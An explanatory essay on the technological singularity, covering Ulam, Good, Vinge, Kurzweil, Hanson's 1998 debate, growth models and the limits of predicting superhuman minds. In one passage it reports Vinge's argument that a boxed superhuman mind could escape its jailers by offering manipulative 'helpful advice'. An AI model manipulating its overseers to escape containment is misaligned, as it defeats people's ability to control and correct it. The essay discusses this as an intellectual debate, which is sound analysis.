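# The technological singularity: whether machine intelligence will outrun human understanding, and what that would change

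## What "the singularity" means and where the idea comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which minds more intelligent than any human change the world so fast and so deeply that earlier ideas of how the world works stop applying. Most writers expect those minds to be machines, though some expect people with computers joined to their brains. Some define the singularity by the speed of the change, others by the arrival of the greater minds or the failure of human foresight. Writers also disagree about when it will come and whether it will come at all. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk said in July 2026 that it had already come.

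A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement therefore need not cause a rapid rise in machine intelligence. When it does, people call the rise an intelligence explosion.

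Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is "hard" if it takes days to months and "soft" if it takes years or decades, though usage varies. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours.

### The history of the word

The word comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, written by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which man chose the word.

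In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines.

Vinge tied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human minds. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first appearance in print on the subject. A decade later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that von Neumann had only had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, greater-than-human minds were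 the essence of the singularity, and without them people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the emphasis back to speed. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their machines. In this version the singularity lasts for years and people survive it in altered form, whereas Vinge had written that the human era would end.

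### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero itself it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

Unbounded growth is only one way for a function to lose its regularity, and Vinge said that the analogy did not require anything to become infinite. Another of Ulam's remarks suggests what a mathematician might have heard in the word. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, and Ulam wrote that this knowledge shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". That is the technique of extending a function beyond the region in which one first knows it. The extension can fail at a singularity, however well one knows the function up to there. Ulam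 does not connect the two remarks, but they fit: a forecaster who extends the past into the future does well until the rules that made the past regular give out. (Von Neumann's own record was mixed. By Ulam's account most of his guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, and his expectation of another calamity soon after it was wrong.)

The other image comes from physics. According to general relativity, matter at the centre of a black hole reaches infinite density, and physicists call that centre a singularity. It is surrounded by the event horizon, a surface from inside which no light or other signal can escape. Kurzweil points out that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are finite anywhere one could measure them. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, but observers outside could learn nothing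 about what happened to the traveller afterwards.

Vinge has compared the singularity to two parts of a black hole. The 1983 piece likened the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre, but the argument that made Vinge known is about the horizon, a limit on what people can see from where they stand. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Ten years later, Vinge made the weaker and much more defensible claim that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable".

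The choice of image matters because a horizon depends on the observer. Even if technology always improved at a finite rate, people might be unable to see past a certain date, though they might see further by changing themselves. Kurzweil takes roughly this position. He concedes that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical discontinuity, but says the change would look like a rupture to people with unenhanced biology.

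### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Popular accounts often place the singularity where an exponential curve goes vertical. An exponential curve never goes vertical. Suppose that some quantity x starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx, with k = 0.1

The solution is x = e^(0.1t), so x is about 2.72 at t = 10 and about 22,000 at t = 100. Every doubling takes the same time, roughly 6.9 units, so no moment on the curve differs in kind from any other. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upwards moves when the vertical scale of the graph changes.

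Now let the growth depend on the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = kx², with k = 0.1

Doubling x now makes it grow four times as fast. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from the starting value of 1 gives 1 − 1/x = kt, so with k = 0.1, x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). At t = 10 the denominator is zero. The solution has the same form as the function 1/x, with the time remaining until t = 10 in place of x, and mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic.

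| Time t | Exponential growth (dx/dt = 0.1x) | Hyperbolic growth (dx/dt = 0.1x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The difference comes from the doubling times. On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit before t = 10.

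Any power of x greater than 1 has the same effect as the square. Growth can also be faster than every exponential without reaching a singularity, as Ord shows with the equation dx/dt = x log x. Its solution is an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every moment. Ord notes that Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a hyperbola because it was hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

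Hyperbolic growth does occur, at least for a while. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious work. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that it matched the actual figures until the 1990s. After that they diverged completely, since the formula implied that the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to half a year by the end of 2025. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*,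 finds a hyperbolic stretch that began around 1700 and, if extended, reaches its singularity in 2030.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that some writers take such a date as a sign that growth must slow down first, while others, especially in Big History, which treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story, take it as a sign of a coming transition. Population growth did slow down. Ord doubts that anyone who models AI progress this way expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model will stop matching reality before its singularity, because some limit or process that the modeller left out will take over. It may still describe a large part of the growth better than an exponential does, as von Foerster's curve did for population.

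### Three schools

None of the main theories of the singularity requires any quantity to reach infinity. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had helped to found, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

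| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future technologies with fair precision. | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
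| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build better technology for making minds smarter, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If each advance in technology speeds up the next, minds that surpass ours will arrive sooner than we would intuitively expect. Those minds could then work on their successors, and a world they shaped would be stranger to us than one that only had better tools.

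The strong claims conflict. A forecaster might predict the technology of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky points out that this forecaster is trying to outguess superhuman minds, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress keeps to its old curve after such minds appear. Under the strong explosion claim, progress would speed up sharply, because the thinking behind it would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict with each other, since anyone who says that intelligence will shoot up towards physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

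Evidence for one strong claim can count against another. If machines overtook human researchers and progress then stayed on a smooth exponential, that would support Kurzweil's method but cast doubt on the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky objected to definitions of the singularity that come with no argument. His example was an older definition from the Extropians, a futurist movement, who defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He also credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had used it 25 years before Vinge's piece in *Omni*. Vinge did introduce the event-horizon meaning.

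### Predicting, checking, understanding and judging

The strong event-horizon claim relies on an example from chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to the argument, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. This example is about prediction, but people who say that superintelligence will pass beyond human understanding often mean other things too, and a single chess move is enough to show how these meanings differ.

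Suppose a chess program far stronger than any human gives up its queen for a pawn. None of the spectators expected the move, but most would have bet on the program to win, and they would have been right. It takes much less knowledge to predict who will win a game than to predict the winner's moves.

People can sometimes check that the sacrifice is sound even if they could not have predicted it. If it forces checkmate in four moves, a patient club player who had no chance of finding it can confirm that it works by going through every reply. But if the benefit appears only thirty moves later, no one can work through all the possibilities by hand, and people have to trust another program or wait for the result.

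A club chess player who has checked every reply to a sacrifice knows that it wins but may not know why. She understands it when she can give the reason, such as that the king has lost its only escape square, and can use the same idea in a position she has never seen. She may never reach that point, because some winning lines may have no reason short enough to state, only a long list of replies that all fail. Understanding also doesn't require prediction, since commentators regularly explain moves they did not foresee.

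Now suppose that the program is advising a father who is playing against his six-year-old daughter. He has checked the move and understands it, but he still has to decide whether to beat her in four moves. That depends on what the game is for, such as spending an afternoon together, teaching her to lose, or making her want to play again tomorrow. The program's analysis assumes that the aim is to win, so it doesn't help him decide. A superintelligence would not be confined to chess, and might reason about fathers and daughters better than any father does. It is harder to know whether people could then still judge for themselves what its conclusions mean for their lives than whether they could have guessed the chess move.

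## Vinge's view that prediction fails once minds exceed ours

Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction, before he made an argument about it. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to the human level. The important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer's extrapolations break down when they reach a mind greater than the writer's own. Yudkowsky put Vinge's account of the letter at the start of *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI.

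### The argument of the 1993 essay

In the 1993 essay, Vinge applied that lesson to the real future. His argument has five steps:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will drive progress, and progress will speed up.
3. Part of that progress will be the creation of still more intelligent minds, in less time.
4. The new world will differ from ours as radically as human life differs from the lives of other animals.
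5. People will therefore have to discard their models of how the world works.

Vinge offered four routes to the first step. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The number of routes made Vinge confident, since only one has to work. He also thought nobody could block them all, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only hand the advance to someone else.

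The next three steps of Vinge's argument rest on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems through trials in the world, where the failures die. A person can instead imagine a rotten log breaking and choose to cross by a bridge. Vinge thought that because humans run such trials in their heads, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran the trials faster still would outpace us by a comparable margin, and developments that people had expected in "a million years" would probably arrive within a century.

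This argument about speed doesn't by itself show that people could not foresee the results, since a fast process can be perfectly predictable. For the fifth step, Vinge turned to his fellow science-fiction writers, especially those who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years away. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future", which was getting closer. Even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to belong beyond it.

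### How the forecast stands

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising it within thirty years. Vinge was less careful in the essay's abstract, where he predicted the technological means to create it "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in March 2023.

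The range came from trends in hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge expected that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s and no singularity would come.

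As of December 2026, Vinge's forecast range has four years left. AI systems now outdo leading specialists at some kinds of intellectual work, but they still fail at some things that most people find easy. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) defines the singularity by the arrival of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that definition it has not happened, despite what Altman and Musk said in July. Vinge's forecast has still held up better than that of Good, who in 1965 thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

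Vinge thought linking people with computers was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. So far, AI has advanced much further than efforts to link people with computers.

### Faster minds and better minds

The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could keep a superhuman machine locked up and use its answers safely. Vinge disagreed. He imagined a prisoner in a house whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does, so a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the jailers' time. Given a few such years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

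Vinge called this kind of mind, human in its workings but faster, weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and used a dog as his example. A dog's mind running a million times faster would get through a thousand years in just under nine hours. Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?", clearly expecting the answer to be no.

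Only the strong kind of superintelligence gives much support to the claim that prediction fails. A sped-up human, which is the weak kind, reaches conclusions that other humans could have reached with more time. Those humans might fall far behind, but no single conclusion would be beyond them. A dog couldn't reach the same conclusions however much time it had. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would upset ordinary ideas of selfhood.

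Weak superhumanity may lead to the strong kind. Vinge added in an aside that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". A dog can't do that rewiring, but a human mind with a few thousand extra years to study brains might well learn to rewire a human one. The dog example also assumes that there is a level of mind as far beyond our reach as ours is beyond a dog's, which is disputed.

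### The 1998 debate

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Then, for two weeks in September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians' email list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

In the replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This was much weaker than "completely unknowable", his phrase of three years earlier. Vinge called the mild version "still very credible". He still supported the strong version too, but only by intuition, and admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that humans could understand higher minds at least in general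 terms. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be not much deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson had little quarrel with the milder wording. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the list on 7 September, he wrote that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion more years of progress might produce minds and worlds that we can't picture. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind that prediction. He found only the analogy with natural selection, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that drive it. He argued that history didn't fit this claim, because rates of progress had risen greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and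 computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, answered that the world might still have too little computing power, compared with human brainpower, for the effect to show.

On 16 September Vinge posted the two claims again and added that they left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". He thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff starting from networks of many small computers, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. Yudkowsky, who was on Vinge's side, had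 made a similar point a few days earlier in a message that Hanson (1998) quoted in his answer. Yudkowsky thought the view was correct, but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge.

Hanson's complaint seems fair to the second claim but not to everything Vinge wrote. By the end of 2030, everyone will know whether the dates Vinge gave in 1993 were wrong. But he never said how to measure "less understandable" or how large a drop would count, although one could imagine comparing how well forecasters do before and after superhuman minds appear.

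A definition based on failed prediction has an odder problem. Another writer had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) replied that, by that definition, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely.

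### Insects and chess players

People on the list liked to say that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and that we could therefore understand nothing about posthumans. Finney had objected to this in July, before the formal debate began, and he reposted his message in September. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison has to be about what they can do. Their instincts contain a crude model of the world that includes people. Butterflies treat us as large animals and get out of the way, which is often the right response to a child with a net. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off us for a very long time. Insects can predict almost nothing that humans do, but they are right about much of what their simple models cover. Finney suggested that we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while missing nearly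 all of their thinking.

This refutes the claim that a much weaker mind can predict nothing about a stronger one. But what the weaker mind can predict may leave out the things that most affect its own future. A farmer who ploughs up a meadow affects its butterflies more than any child with a net, and no butterfly can foresee the ploughing. Lice and cockroaches are also unusually favourable examples, since they are among the species that happened to benefit from humans.

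Chess allows a more exact test, because everyone agrees on what counts as a move or a result. The strong event-horizon claim is sound when applied to moves. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it does, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the predictor has no machine to help, since a second copy of the program would reveal the moves. Very simple games are another exception. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence would have no better moves than theirs.

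The result of a chess game is easier to predict than the individual moves, as with the queen sacrifice. As a program gets stronger, spectators become surer of the result even though they are less sure of its next move. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, and in the Arbital article he illustrates it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks each of its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same beliefs about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

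The difference comes from knowing how each opponent picks its moves. If Deep Blue plays something you thought very unlikely, it has probably found a move better than the best one you could see, and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a blunder, and you can expect to win sooner. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play to the end without this knowledge, but people need it to predict the likely outcome without predicting the moves.

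This is easy in chess because the spectators know that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, and because the program can act only within the game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence at large in the world would have no such limits, and people might not know what it wanted. Predicting that it would get what it wanted would then be of little use, though people could still recognise some of its means. Yudkowsky imagines finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently and that something very clever designed them, without any idea of what the power was for.

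In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and the power to shape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it is built, and predict that the world will settle into whichever state best satisfies one of them. Bostrom also thought it safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light.

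Bostrom saw some of the limits of this. We can know that a mind wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible without knowing how it would arrange matter or what life there would feel like.

 

The assumption about mistakes is even weaker. Bostrom's method works only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. A forecaster who doubts that they can do this still doesn't know the machine's goal.

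Bostrom also objected that if the strong claim were true and nothing about the world after the singularity were predictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. Vinge did not write as though he believed the strong claim either. He said that if the change came slowly enough, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

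The strong claim therefore holds for a superhuman mind's actions, but people can still predict outcomes, at least where they know the goal and the limits of the field. This explains why science-fiction writers got stuck. A novel about a superhuman mind has to show what that mind says and does, scene by scene, and a lesser mind can't work that out. Predicting only how things will turn out is easier, but it requires knowing what the superhuman mind is trying to achieve.

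### If no singularity comes

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that he was wrong. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, and he returned to his strong claim that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Long-term planning makes little sense in such a future, so he planned for futures without a singularity.

He thought software was the most plausible cause of failure. In the 1998 replies, Vinge had already imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible, and gave this essayist a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, which Vinge did not claim was true, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If each doubling of hardware power adds one unit of effectiveness, a thousandfold increase adds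 about ten units and a millionfold increase adds about twenty. Exponential progress in chips would therefore produce only slow, steady progress in what they can do.

In the 2007 talk he described how such a failure might happen. Large software projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for more powerful chips because nobody can use them, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical limit. Research that depended on better computers then stagnates. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

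Vinge sketched three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, the great powers resume the standoff of the Cold War, and environmental stress makes it more dangerous. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and very long lives give people a personal stake in the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time, if it is lucky. Vinge found the third much more plausible than the second. As a remedy, he proposed self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would first require the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, to fall at least tenfold.

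Vinge also wrote in 1998 that he would bet on stagnation if engineers kept writing large systems as deterministic programs. He thought the singularity was probably on its way if, perhaps in ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than machines. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on brains, began to dominate AI research around 2012. Engineers now train the most capable systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and demand for advanced chips has risen sharply. This doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, but if 2030 passes without one, the cause is unlikely to be the one Vinge thought most plausible, that people would have powerful hardware and not know how to use it.

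## Kurzweil's view that people keep up by merging with machines

Kurzweil agrees with Vinge that an ordinary human mind will lose track of what superhuman minds are doing, but he expects people to join their brains to the machines, so that their understanding grows as fast as the technology does. His view rests on a law about the pace of technology and a forecast that human brains can keep up with that pace. The evidence for the law is much stronger than the evidence for the forecast.

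### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. DNA allowed faster biological experiments, and computers now help engineers design computers. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

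His mathematical model is short. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

That is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = bNV, and the solution is an exponential of an exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints for this case is a mistake, because it simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to the double exponential he describes.) The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. People who expect progress to slow down reject that assumption.

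As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend is therefore older than Moore's law, which covers only chips. Chips were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

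In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil extends the graph to 2023. By his figures, a dollar that year bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which means a doubling about every sixteen months. This is slower than his law led him to expect in 2005, when he put the doubling time at about a year and thought it would keep shrinking. Doubling every year for those eighteen years would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, more than twenty times the actual one.

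His description of the graph has changed too. In 2001 he stressed that the points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Discussing the 2024 book with Science Friday, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line". The online collection *Ray Kurzweil* quotes him as saying the gain since 1939 is 75 quadrillion-fold, which works out at a doubling every eighteen months. So the exponential growth in computing has held up very well, but its growth rate has not kept rising steadily.

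### S-curves

Nothing grows exponentially for ever. A common model of growth towards a limit L is the S-curve:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

When x is 1% of L, the bracket equals 0.99 and the growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of L, and then it slows towards zero. A forecaster who has only the early data can't tell this curve from an exponential. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose work Kurzweil draws on, thinks that technological change as a whole follows an S-curve, and that the acceleration of recent centuries is only its first half.

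Kurzweil accepts that each particular technology follows an S-curve. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, with transistor features only a few atoms wide. But he argues that when one technology nears its limit, people move to another, and the successive S-curves together produce exponential growth. By his count, computing has already made four such shifts. He contrasts technology with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Technology, he argues, builds on its own growing stock of methods and on human ingenuity, and he doesn't expect it to reach the physical limits of computation this century.

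Four successful handovers are a reason to expect another, but they don't guarantee that a successor will be ready. Airliners, for example, moved from propellers to jets, and more than sixty years later they still fly at about the speed of the early jets. Concorde was faster, but it never became the normal way to travel.

### The milestone chart

Computing covers little more than a century, so Kurzweil supports his claim that acceleration is as old as life with a graph in *The Six Epochs*. Each point is a milestone, such as the first mammals, agriculture or the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer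 and the World Wide Web.

The line on these axes indicates hyperbolic growth, in which every milestone comes halfway between the last one and the present, though Kurzweil takes it as a sign of exponential progress. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next milestone came about halfway between then and now. The personal computer was nearly thirty years old when Kurzweil published the graph, and the Web had arrived about halfway through that period. Growth that followed this pattern exactly would reach its singularity on the date from which Kurzweil counts backwards, not in 2045.

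That date should make a reader suspicious, because a bias in the lists could produce the same line. Suppose that one equally important event had happened every year for a million years, with no acceleration. A historian who knows more about recent times picks ten events from between 10 and 100 years ago, ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. The average gap between events is 9 years in the most recent period, 90 in the one before and 900 in the one before that. These gaps lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes and seem to show acceleration, but only because the historian picked a larger share of the recent events.

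Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choices. He combined fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters, which also showed the trend.

Using many lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not any bias they share from living in the present. The lists also aren't fully independent, since Modis wrote two of the fifteen. His clusters include the first orangutan, which is a turning point in the history of life only for someone tracing the branch that leads to apes.

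Still, the bias can't explain all of the acceleration. Historians haven't missed any Ice Age invention comparable to the steam engine, and early toolmakers really did go for thousands of years with little change. Technological change has sped up, but the graph can't show how regular the acceleration has been, and a forecaster needs it to be regular.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress, measured by the time between major technical shifts, doubles every decade. He concludes from this that the twenty-first century will produce as much progress as about 20,000 years at the year 2000's rate.

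He seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade closes at twice the rate of 2000, the next at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times, so the total is:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method gives another of his figures, that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). But the rate would rise throughout each decade instead of jumping at the start. With smooth growth, the total progress over 100 years is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, or about 14,800 years' worth.

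| Assumption | Progress from 2000 to 2100, in years at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Rate doubles every decade, each decade counted at its closing rate | 20,460 |
| Rate doubles every decade, smooth growth | about 14,800 |
| Rate doubles every twenty years, smooth growth | about 900 |
| Rate never changes | 100 |

The doubling time affects the estimate much more than the choice of method does. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the century's total falls by about 94%. Kurzweil's doubling time describes the same sort of gaps between milestones as his chart does, and nobody has defined a unit of progress that others could use to check it. His assumptions also put about half of the century's progress in the 2090s, so the years up to 2026 are a weak test of them.

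### Kurzweil's answer to Vinge

Kurzweil finds it hard to look beyond Vinge's event horizon, but he thinks people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about what lies beyond it. His examples are very general. By 2100, he says, most intelligence will be nonbiological and trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours, and it will still represent human civilisation. This is close to Hanson's view that humans can understand higher minds in general terms. Such understanding is limited, and in the 2024 book Kurzweil writes that "we cannot say with confidence what life will be like" afterwards.

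His more important answer is that people's ability to understand will change, so the break in history exists only for what he calls "unenhanced biological humanity". He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of it to make themselves even more intelligent. Kurzweil agrees that nobody with an ordinary brain could follow their work, but the scientists could, and he expects people to become like them.

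In 2005 Kurzweil expected billions of robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. In his 2024 book he emphasizes linking the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects this to happen in the 2030s, when the artificial part of a mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, he predicts, the expansion will be millions-fold. His claim that people will keep up in understanding depends on how soon they can expand their minds, and he thinks "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

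A dialogue in *The Six Epochs* suggests what happens to people who decline to merge with machines. Molly, a character from 2004, worries that the machines will keep her happy but uninformed. George, a machine from 2048, tells her that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced first. Kurzweil's view of people who stay as they are is much the same as Vinge's.

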